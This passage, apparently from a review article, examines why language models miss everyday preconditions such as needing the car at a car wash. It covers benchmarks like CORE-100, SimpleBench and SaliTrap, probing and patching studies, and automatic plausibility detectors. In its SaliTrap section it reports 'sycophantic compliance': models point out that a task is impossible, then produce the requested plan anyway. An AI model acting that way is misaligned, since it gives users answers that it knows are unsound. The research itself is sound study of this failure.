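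Li and colleagues designed their second test, CORE-100, to rule out such differences. It has 100 pairs of everyday scenarios, and the scenarios in each pair differ by one small edit. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" reverses the right answer, because a couch is too heavy to carry.

Five people rated every version of each scenario, and the researchers kept the scenario only if at least four agreed on the right action. Two auditors also had to agree that the edit changed only the intended fact. Of 141 candidate scenarios, 100 passed. The researchers finalized each batch before running any model on it, so they couldn't favor scenarios that models got wrong.

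Each model then chose between two actions, seven times per version. Two shares summarize its choices:

- *pA* is how often the model chooses the action that the precondition requires when the precondition applies, such as driving to get the car washed.
- *pR* is how often it still chooses that action after the edit has removed the precondition, such as driving to buy the gift card.

Selectivity is the difference between them:

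*S* = *pA* − *pR*

A model that always responds correctly to the edit has a selectivity of 1. A model that always recommends driving has a selectivity of 0, because its *pA* and *pR* are both 1. GPT-5.4 chose the required action in 92% of cases where the precondition applied and in 31% of cases where it did not, so its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters' selectivity was 0.867.

| Model | *pA* | *pR* | *S* |
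|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
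| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

A test that covers only the cases where the precondition applies reports *pA* and ignores *pR*. GPT-5.4 would get 92% on such a test. If both versions count equally, its accuracy is the average of 92% and 69%, or about 80%. In general, the one-sided test overstates accuracy by half the difference between the two error rates:

½ × (over-application rate − miss rate)

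For GPT-5.4, this is half the difference between 31 and 8, or about 11 points. All ten models over-applied preconditions more often than they missed them, so the one-sided test overstates their performance. It also changes the ranking, with Claude Opus 4.6 first on *pA* but fourth among the models on selectivity. Going by its most frequent answer to each version, that model missed no preconditions in the 100 scenarios but over-applied 19.

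Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. For DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, however, the 95% confidence intervals include the raters' score of 0.867, so their lower scores could be due to chance. The human score is also somewhat inflated, because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the test. The gap is clearer for models such as GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout.

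CORE-100 confirms that models do worst on presence scenarios. Across all models, *pA* was 0.73 for these scenarios and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other families. GPT-5.4 chose the required action in only 47% of its answers to presence scenarios. In one scenario, the choice is whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car. On average, models chose driving, the required action, 46% of the time.

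These scores measure the choice of action, not the reasons given for it. A correct choice can come with a bad explanation, as with Sonar's argument about calories, so the share of sound explanations may be lower than the scores.

### How distance affects the answer

To find out what determines the choice, Li and colleagues also studied seven open models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. They compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as answers to the car-wash question. They varied the distance in 14 steps, from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop.

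Distance is relevant to whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop, but it shouldn't matter for a car wash, because the car has to be there. A model that treated this requirement as decisive would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, and by about the same margin. None of the seven models did. As distance grew, each model's preference for walking declined in much the same way for both destinations. The need for the car only shifted that preference toward driving by a roughly constant amount.

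When the car wash was 100 meters away, six of the seven models preferred walking. Their average preferences ranged from 2.2 to 13.8 in log-odds, which means that "walk" was between about nine and a million times as probable as "drive". The distance at which these models switched to driving ranged from 200 meters to 3 kilometers.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving at every distance, but the coffee-shop results suggest that it did so because its preference for walking was weak from the start. Even for coffee 10 meters away, that preference was only 0.9, or about 2.5 to 1. Needing the car shifted its preference by 2.5 toward driving, which put driving ahead by about 1.6, or 5 to 1. The same shift would not have overcome a much stronger preference for walking.

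The models had to answer immediately in this experiment, although several of them normally write out their reasoning first. This probably matters, because GPT-OSS-120B chose driving in only one of the ten runs that Wunderlich reports, where it also had to give a reason. Those runs also used different distances and wording. The sweeps are therefore better evidence of a model's first inclination than of its considered answer. Still, HOB's results for strong and weak cues are consistent with the sweeps, and in that test the models answered in their own words.

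### BrainBench and SimpleBench

Two other tests cover a wider range of everyday reasoning. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 short questions, five in each of 20 categories. One question asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider.

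Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering, scored highest at 80.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, or 74.0% with extended thinking, and the much older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The models averaged 40% on questions like the rental-car one, which tied for hardest. GPT-4o and its smaller version got none of these right, so the other six models must have averaged about 53%, about what they would get by guessing between two options.

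The models also changed their answers from run to run. The best one answered correctly every time on only 74% of the questions. Tang reports ten runs per question, but also 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. The scores fit three runs. GPT-4o got 87% in one five-question category, which matches 13 correct answers out of 15, while ten runs would give 50 answers, and no score out of 50 rounds to 87%. Ten runs would probably have exposed more inconsistency.

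Three of BrainBench's questions never got a correct answer from any model. The models may share a weakness, or the expected answers may be debatable, and it's hard to tell which because the benchmark has no formal human baseline. Some categories also involve wordplay or stereotypes, such as assuming that a surgeon is a man, so the overall score isn't a rate of commonsense errors.

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test about space, time and social situations, with some trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a summary by a research group that tracks AI progress, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and each model answers every question five times. The human baseline is an average of 83.7%, from only nine people.

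Models have quickly approached that average. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7% on SimpleBench. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%. Claude Fable took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%, as Doroshenko recorded in a newsletter. Claude Fable's score was still just below the human average.

In the September 8 scores on Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company, Claude Fable 5.1 (86.6%) and GPT-6 Astra Pro (86.5%) were above the human average. GPT-6 Astra, at 83.6%, was level with it.

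This result does not show that Fable 5.1 has better common sense than most people. Nine people each answered 25 questions, giving 225 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way, which is larger than Fable 5.1's lead. The earlier claim that people were 1.8 points ahead of Claude Fable was just as uncertain.

The standard prompt may also help the models. It describes the model as an expert that always picks the most realistic answer, and it includes an instruction to think step by step. Someone asking a chatbot for everyday advice is unlikely to add either.

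### Tests of newer models

No one appears to have published CORE-100 or BrainBench scores for Claude Fable 5.1 or the GPT-6 models. The most recent broad test of simple tasks is Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some with images. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

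The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family of related prompts counted only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated runs and variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra as the top model on this stricter measure, with 92.4%, so even the best model was unreliable on about one family in 13.

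Visual tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, produced 73% of the wrong answers, so most of these failures were not commonsense errors. Only 16 of the 544 prompts are in the commonsense and physical reasoning category, so a model could get all 16 wrong and still score 97% overall.

Current models may have a separate weakness in making everyday inferences from pictures. In Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 were shown a photograph of library shelves and asked whether two more white books would fit. All three models said no on each of three attempts. The expected answer is yes, because the shelf has gaps.

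The examples on that page don't give an error rate, and at least one is debatable. In that one, the models had to identify which side of a painting a traveler entered from. The expected answer is the bottom edge, but they answered the lower-left side, which many people might accept.

### What the scores leave open about ordinary use

All of these tests focus on situations where their designers expected errors. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Tang built BrainBench's categories from known failures. The scenarios in CORE-100 weren't selected based on past model failures, but every pair sets a tempting cue against a precondition, and most requests for advice contain no such conflict.

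*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a distinction from software engineering between testing to discover faults and testing to assess reliability. Assessing reliability requires a sample of what the intended users will ask. Such a sample may reveal fewer new faults, but it gives better evidence of how often the system will fail those users.

This error could be much rarer in everyday use than in tests. The models tested in CORE-100 missed the requirement to bring an object along in about 27% of presence scenarios. If one in every 200 requests for everyday advice had such a requirement, and models missed it just as often, about one answer in 740 would contain this error. The one in 200 is only an illustration, because no published study seems to have measured the real share. Ordinary requests may also be easier, since users often mention details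 that make the requirement obvious.

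## Do models lack the knowledge, or fail to use it?

The evidence mostly suggests that models from 2026 often have the relevant everyday fact but give an answer that ignores it. One gap in this evidence is that the most direct test questioned models again only about problems they had already noticed. Some errors by smaller models from before about 2022 probably did come from missing or poorly learned knowledge.

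Asking a model directly about a fact it missed can help distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to use it. If the model never learned that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, it should also answer a direct question about that fact incorrectly. If it learned the fact but something else outweighs it, such as a short distance or a recommendation it has already written, it should answer the direct question correctly and still fail the task.

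### What people leave unwritten

People rarely write down what everyone knows, so text gives a distorted picture of everyday life. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call this distortion reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Per mile traveled in the United States, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as airplanes, yet the text mentioned motorcycle crashes less than half as often as plane crashes.

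Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why people leave commonsense facts unstated. Speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. They also prefer to talk about what is interesting, so they are more likely to mention a pencil's color if it is blue than if it is yellow. Some facts almost never appear in text because children learn them by handling things, before they can talk. One is that an object can't be in two places at once. The car-wash question requires a fact close to this one, that a car left at home isn't at the car wash.

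Text does contain indirect evidence of such facts. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A model could learn a lot from these hints without reading the facts directly.

Research on typical colors suggests that large models have the knowledge. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) introduced a test based on people's judgments of what color things usually are. Word frequency can be misleading about this, since "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) compared models on the 198 objects in the test that have one typical color, such as carrots. Choosing the color that most often precedes the object's name in books was right 43.9% of the time. RoBERTa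 (42.9%) and GPT-2 XL (40.4%) did no better. With five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached 82.3% and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, reached 80.8%.

Without the examples, PaLM scored only 53.0%. Five examples, presumably about other objects, can't have taught it the color of a carrot, so much of the gap between 53.0% and 80.8% must come from knowledge that PaLM had but didn't use without examples. Color is a simple property, however, and Liu and colleagues caution against generalizing from it.

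*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reviews the evidence and concludes that large models overcome reporting bias only to some extent. It notes that the bias can affect people too, since blind people's beliefs about the usual colors of animals fit the incomplete information in what sighted people say. The strongest recent case for missing knowledge concerns models that combine images and text. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that captions leave out what viewers can see for themselves, and that this is a key reason such models struggle with basic reasoning. In its experiments, adding data or making the models larger didn't appear to help, although this could change at much larger scales.

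### Facts that a cue outweighs

The distance experiments by Li and colleagues support the view that models have the knowledge but fail to use it. All seven models gave driving higher odds for a car wash than for a coffee shop at the same distance, which they would not have done if they had learned nothing about what a car wash requires. The difference was 2.0 to 10.1 log-odds, which multiplies the odds of driving by between about 7 and 24,000, but it usually wasn't enough to outweigh a short distance.

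Li and colleagues also altered parts of the question. Hiding, neutralizing or contradicting the distance moved every model toward driving. Altering the user's goal, which makes the car necessary, had smaller effects in both directions. If the models had worked out from the goal that the car was needed, altering the goal should have moved all of them toward walking. Part of the shift toward driving may therefore come from a simple association between the words "car" and "drive".

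A model can also fail to use a fact because of what it has already written. Once it has written that the user should walk, it is likely to go on to justify walking. This could explain why some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers in Jo's test mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking.

### SaliTrap: impossible tasks with plenty of numbers

SaliTrap, a test published in July 2026 in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, was designed to distinguish between the two accounts. Each of its 1,145 items asks for a plan or a calculation that makes no sense because something in the task is impossible. The items fall into four categories:

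- **Missing prerequisite (195 items).** A worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time. How many trips are needed, and what will they cost?
- **Environmental mismatch (164 items).** An expedition in a very strong magnetic field wants the cheapest navigation plan, and compasses are among the options.
- **Temporal or physiological violation (301 items).** A student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise the score on an exam from the day before yesterday.
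- **Rule mismatch (485 items).** A shopper wants to pay a supermarket with amusement-park tokens and asks how much change to expect.

Every item must meet three conditions: common knowledge is enough to recognize the impossibility, no part of the question can be answered without addressing it, and the numbers make the request look like an ordinary planning problem. Items contain six such numbers on average. A correct response points out the impossibility and doesn't give a plan or result that assumes the task is possible. For the funnel item, "38 trips" is wrong because the sand would run out of the bottom.

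Experts wrote the first scenarios, and language models produced variations. One of four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro) attempted each candidate item. If it avoided the trap, another model rewrote the item to hide the trap better. The final set includes only items that caused a failure and then caused the same kind of failure in most of five repeat attempts. Because the researchers selected items for failure, the scores are weak evidence of how often these failures happen in ordinary use, as the paper acknowledges.

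#### Missing a trap and complying with one

A judge model sorted the responses by when, if ever, they pointed out the problem. A response can miss the problem completely and calculate the number of trips, work through the numbers and point out the problem late, or point it out at the start and produce the plan anyway, which the paper calls "sycophantic compliance". A model that misses the problem could either lack the knowledge or fail to use it, but one that points out the problem and then ignores it must have had the knowledge.

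The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows how often a model complied when it had noticed the trap early.

| Model | Avoided the trap (%) | Noticed early but complied (%) | Noticed late or never (%) | Complied after noticing early (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 31.1 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 32.4 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5 | 13.2 | 41.1 | 23 |
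| GPT-5.4 | 41.2 | 21.1 | 37.1 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 22.9 | 49.4 | 45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 28.6 | 62 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9 | 42.4 | 33.2 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 59.7 | 40 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 60.0 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 | 51.8 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1 | 27.8 | 59.7 | 70 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 59.0 | 73 |

The paper defines the "late or never" figure as only the share of responses that never raise the problem. But the figure probably also includes responses that raise it late, because for 11 of the 12 models the first three columns add up to about 100, with no remainder for late responses.

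GLM-5.1 noticed the trap early on 71% of the items, slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (68%), but avoided it only half as often. Most of the difference between the two models therefore lies in what they did after noticing the trap. The paper reports that after recognizing a trap, GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time and Kimi K2 81.8%, but those figures exclude cases in which the model noticed the trap and refused. With refusals included, GLM-5.1 complied in 62% of the cases where it noticed the trap early, and Kimi K2 in 64%.

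A model can recognize that a plan won't work and still comply with the request. For example, it could warn that a funnel can't hold sand, then do the arithmetic because the user asked for it. Under the judge's rules, this counts as a failure, although few readers would think the plan works. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly above the human raters on CORE-100 but avoided only 14.4% of SaliTrap's traps, which also suggests that SaliTrap measures more than everyday knowledge.

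Difficulty varied by category. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 63.1% of the rule mismatches but only 30.3% of the missing prerequisites. GPT-5.5 did better on missing prerequisites (52.8%) than on any other category, although the paper describes them as consistently the hardest. In all four categories, models avoided fewer traps when the item contained more numbers. Models may be more likely to start calculating when they see numbers, but this evidence is only a correlation. A stronger test would add numbers to an item and leave the rest of that item unchanged.

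All 12 models failed 207 of the items. The study reports no human scores, so it's unclear how many of those items most adults would pass.

#### Asking again without the task

To test whether the models had the knowledge, the researchers went back to the cases in which one of four models had noticed the trap early but complied. In one version of the test, they removed the story, the numbers and the request, and asked only whether the central claim was realistic and why. Kimi K2 now answered correctly in 90.1% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 91.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 94.1% and GLM-5.1 in 96.5%.

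The researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. The conclusion is convincing for these cases but unsurprising, because the models had already pointed out the problem in their first response. Cases in which a model never mentioned the trap would be more informative, but the researchers didn't ask the models about those again. The test covered only about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's failures and a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's.

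The direct questions also lacked a control. All of them were about impossible things, so a model that called everything impossible would have scored 100%. Including feasible cases, such as carrying sand in a bucket, would have prevented this.

### Looking inside the model

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for the knowledge in a model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state.

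A linear probe is a simple program used to extract one piece of information from those numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes or no depending on the total. Researchers set the weights using examples with known answers, then test the probe on new ones. Here the probe had to detect whether a hidden precondition applied, using 100 everyday scenarios and a rewritten version of each in which it didn't. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, two open models, compared with 50% for guessing.

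The model may not use a signal that a probe can detect. The researchers train the probe, and it can pick up any information in the hidden state, whether or not later layers use it. A probe could probably also detect whether a question mentions a car wash or a tire shop, even in a model that recommends walking to both.

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman gave the model a version of the question that stated the precondition outright, and saved the hidden state of the last token at one layer. They then ran the ordinary question, replaced the corresponding hidden state with the saved one, and measured how far the model's preference moved toward the right answer. They report this shift in nats, the same unit as the log-odds in the car-wash experiments.

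| Model | Right answer's lead before the patch | After the patch | Change | Change when the precondition didn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.40 | 7.78 | +6.38 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.49 | 0.42 | −0.07 | +0.03 |

In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised the average odds of the right answer from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1. It had little effect where the precondition didn't apply and "walk" was right. If the patch had simply carried over an answer such as "drive", it should have greatly lowered the odds of the right answer there. The saved state therefore seems to contain something the model can combine with the rest of the question.

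In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch had almost no effect. The researchers call this a textbook case of knowledge that is present but not used in the decision. They may instead have patched the wrong place. They replaced one token's hidden state at layer 20, but the probe did equally well at layer 7, and the model may use the information earlier or at other tokens. They acknowledge that patching several layers might have worked.

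The probe may also have partly learned to recognize rewritten prompts by their wording. The scenarios come from the Heuristic Override Benchmark, so the rewritten prompts may differ from the originals in more than the precondition. The probe's accuracy passed 80% within the first few layers of both models, as one would expect if some of the signal came from the wording.

In the same study, a stronger probe signal was only weakly correlated with a stronger preference for the right answer (0.125 in Qwen3-14B and 0.224 in GPT-OSS-20B). This could be because the models make little use of the signal, or because the probe partly learned the wording. The patching result for Qwen3-14B is the better evidence because it involved changing the hidden state and observing the effect. But it comes from one model with 14 billion parameters, so extending it to systems such as Claude Opus 4.7 is a guess.

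### Do models represent plausibility?

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model's hidden state separates events that could happen from events that couldn't. Its four categories are probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday).

Researchers took pairs of sentences that differed only in category, such as "probable" and "impossible", and subtracted the model's hidden state for one sentence from its hidden state for the other. They averaged these differences to get a direction from one category to the other. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked as well as or better than comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences, even on sentences from other collections.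 Probabilities were misleading when an absurd sentence contained related words, as in "The scientific research was funded by the microscope".

The directions also matched people's judgments. The researchers used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible:

| Event | People | Predicted from hidden states | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
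| Clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

These predictions came from Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from 2024. They are relevant to generated explanations because models generate words according to their probability. If the probabilities barely distinguish a car from a cloud, a model could write an absurd sentence even though its hidden state clearly represents the event as impossible.

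The study only briefly addresses the concern that models may not use a readable signal. The researchers added the directions to the hidden states of two small models as they completed sentences. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "tape measure" or "ruler". With the "impossible" direction added, its completions included "telescope" and "microscope". Other completions barely changed or turned into fragments, so this is only early evidence that the directions influence what a model writes.

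The directions were much less reliable in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. T5-large, which generated many of the faulty explanation graphs, has 770 million. It wasn't part of this study and has a different design, but its size makes it more likely that errors such as "fast food; has context; salads" reflected poorly learned knowledge. A 2026 model that overlooks the car probably has the knowledge but fails to use it.

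#### A test in which people did better

*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, April 2026) reports a result that seems to suggest the opposite. The study used ambiguous Turkish sentences such as "The bodyguard of the fashion model who ran away from reporters was very strong." Either person could have run away, but the fashion model is more likely to have done so. In half of the 40 sentences, the more likely person was the one named second in the English translation, as in this example, and in the other half it was the one named first.

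Eighty-six Turkish speakers read the sentences and said who was meant. They chose the first person 65.2% of the time when plausibility favored that reading and 26.3% when it didn't, a shift of 38.9 percentage points. Karakaş tested language models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to two continuations, one for each reading. A Turkish version of GPT-2 didn't shift. A Turkish model with 1.5 billion parameters shifted 10 points in the same direction as the speakers, and Qwen3-30B shifted 20 points in the opposite direction.

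The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Lepori and colleagues tested whether models represent plausibility when a sentence describes one clear event. Karakaş tested whether models use plausibility to choose between two possible grammatical readings. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, and Karakaş suggests that models may have the knowledge but not apply it consistently.

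The Turkish results are also too limited to show that language models generally fail where people succeed. The study left out the strongest models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model is below the size at which Lepori and colleagues found reliable directions, so it may not have represented plausibility well. Qwen3-30B was tested on only 20 of the sentences, and its 20-point shift is the difference between seven and nine choices out of ten. A finer measure, based on how strongly it preferred each reading, also went in the wrong direction, but the size of that effect was very uncertain.

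The study also didn't include a direct question about whether a fashion model or a bodyguard is more likely to run away from reporters. So a wrong reading could mean either that a language model lacked the knowledge or that it had the knowledge but didn't apply it to the sentence.

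## How can commonsense errors be detected?

Automatic detectors catch many absurd statements but often miss obvious omissions. In a 2024 test, sentence probability identified the more plausible of two sentences 71 to 97% of the time, depending on the kind of pair, compared with 95 to 100% for people. A set of scores for step-by-step reasoning, published in 2022, was only somewhat better than chance at finding commonsense errors unless it had a human-written solution to compare against. Language models used as judges can agree with people about 90% of the time, but one judge in the CORE-100 study rejected nearly every correct answer of one kind.

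The classifier behind SeCA, the critic that filtered GPT-3's triples, and the search for contradictory explanations can also detect errors, but each suits only one kind of output or error. The methods below work on ordinary sentences, so in principle they could apply to any free-text explanation.

### Sentence probability

The simplest detector uses the probabilities that a language model computes anyway. A program adds up their logarithms over all the tokens in a sentence:

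log *P*(sentence) = Σ log *P*(token | earlier tokens)

A higher total means the model assigns the sentence a higher probability. The method needs no training or prompt, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies increasingly restrict.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested log probability as a measure of plausibility, using pairs of sentences that differ only in how plausible they are. They used the base and instruction-trained versions of three open models with 7 billion parameters each. The table shows how often the more plausible sentence had the higher probability. Guessing would give 50%.

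| More plausible | Less plausible | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop. | The laptop bought the teacher. | 93–97% | 100% |
| The actor won the award. | The actor won the battle. | 91–93% | 99% |
| The nanny tutored the boy. | The boy tutored the nanny. | 71–82% | 95% |

The last row is the hardest because both sentences describe something that could happen, and only the roles differ. Explanations can contain similar errors, such as the earlier example of a dog that throws a ball at its owner. Every word fits the scene, but the dog and the owner have swapped roles.

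#### Why a likely sentence need not be plausible

A sentence's probability depends on many things besides plausibility, most obviously length. If every token has a probability of 0.2, a 5-token sentence has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and a 15-token sentence has a probability of 0.2¹⁵, or about 1 in 30 billion. The longer sentence is about ten million times less likely, even if it is true and the shorter one is absurd. Averaging over the tokens reduces this problem, but rare words still lower the score, and reporting bias distorts it.

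The two sentences in each of Kauf and colleagues' pairs have nearly the same words and length, which keeps most of these influences constant. Someone checking an explanation usually has a single sentence without a matching one to compare, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well a fixed cutoff would separate sensible sentences from absurd ones.

When a model scores how probable its own explanation is, the errors will tend to score well too, because the model generated tokens to which it assigned fairly high probability. A different model might help, but it may have the same gaps in commonsense knowledge if it was trained on similar text.

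Kauf and colleagues also tested whether the method takes context into account. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd by itself but sensible after a sentence about a girl who dressed up as a canary. In 90 to 99% of items, depending on the model, the surprising word (here, "beak") was more probable after a helpful sentence than after an unhelpful one. The whole target sentence was more probable in only 76 to 84% of items. Scoring a long sentence as a whole can miss one absurd word because the models quickly adjusted their predictions after that word, and the later words were sometimes even more probable in the odd version.

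Checking each word separately would avoid that problem but raise false alarms, because a name or an unusual detail can also be improbable. No version of the method is well suited to detecting omissions. For example, "You should walk, because the car wash is only 50 meters away" overlooks that the car has to be at the car wash, but it contains no improbable word.

### Trained plausibility estimators

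An alternative is to train a model specifically to judge whether a statement fits common sense. Vera, released in 2023, is one such model. According to Cui and colleagues, it was trained on about 7 million commonsense statements, and the version they tested has 5 billion parameters. West and colleagues' critic was similar, but it judged only one model's triples.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation*, describe how such an estimator turns a statement into a score. A language model processes the statement, and a small added network converts the hidden state of the final token into a single number, *z*. A standard formula then converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

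*s* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

A *z* of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a *z* of −2 gives 0.12. The estimator labels a statement plausible if its score is above 0.5. Unlike a raw sentence probability, this score can be used to judge a single statement without comparing it with others.

An estimator can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. One example in the 2024 paper is "Mr. July ordered wires for dinner at a Chinese restaurant". An estimator should reject this sentence because people don't eat wires, but it could instead reject it because "Mr. July" is an odd name. Human-written test items often contain accidental patterns of this kind, and an estimator can score well by learning them.

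Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the training data. Their program finds the nouns and related words that most affect the estimator's score, replaces them with words that have similar meanings, and treats the new sentences as implausible. The estimator then has to learn that one word can change whether a sentence is plausible. They report a 3.07% improvement over the best earlier methods across nine test collections.

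The replacement step probably produces some wrong training labels. For example, replacing "dog" with "cat" in "The dog slept on the sofa" leaves a plausible sentence, but the program would still label it implausible. The overall improvement suggests, however, that the useful examples outweigh the mislabeled ones.

The statements used for training and testing also come largely from multiple-choice questions, with each wrong option turned into a false statement. These wrong options may not resemble the mistakes in generated explanations, so high accuracy on them is only indirect evidence that an estimator would catch an error like "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing".

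An estimator that scores one statement at a time also cannot detect what a set of statements leaves out. For example, "Fifty meters is a short distance" and "Walking saves fuel" both deserve high scores, even if the explanation containing them omits something important. It cannot detect a contradiction between two individually sensible statements either, unless someone first joins them into one statement.

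### ComPaSS: measuring a change in meaning

Cui and colleagues' 2025 method, ComPaSS, needs no training on labeled statements. It is based on the idea that speakers leave out commonsense details because listeners already take them for granted. Adding such a detail should therefore barely change a sentence's meaning, while adding an implausible one should change it a lot.

The penguin example works as follows:

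1. A program writes a sentence without the detail: "There is a penguin."
2. It writes a version for each candidate detail: "There is a black penguin" and "There is a green penguin."
3. A model converts each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. The program compares each new vector with the original one, and ranks the details from the smallest change to the largest.

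Vectors are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two for simplicity. Suppose the original sentence has the vector (3, 4), the black penguin (4, 3) and the green penguin (5, 0). Each vector has a length of 5.

- Black: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
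- Green: (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.60

"Black" changes the meaning less, so it ranks as more plausible.

ComPaSS can correct for some reporting bias. People often write "black sheep" because it is an idiom, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overestimated how common black sheep are. ComPaSS ranked the colors of sheep more accurately, especially when it used a model trained on images as well as text.

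The table compares rankings from several methods with reference rankings, which come from human annotations or labeled images. It uses Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | Colors | Shapes | Materials | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability (Mistral, 7B) | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Vera | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
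| ComPaSS (Mistral, 7B) | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| ComPaSS (EVA-CLIP, images and text) | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

ComPaSS did clearly better than sentence probability on shapes, but its lead on everyday questions was only 0.01, on a test of just 55 questions. The results also depend on how good the vectors are. The Mistral model in the ComPaSS row had extra training to distinguish similar sentences from dissimilar ones. With RoBERTa, which had no such training, ComPaSS matched sentence probability on this color test and did worse on three others.

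Even the best correlation in the table leaves many items out of order. Choosing between two options is easier. On the same collection, EVA-CLIP picked the more plausible of two colors 95.4% of the time, compared with 94.6% for GPT-4.

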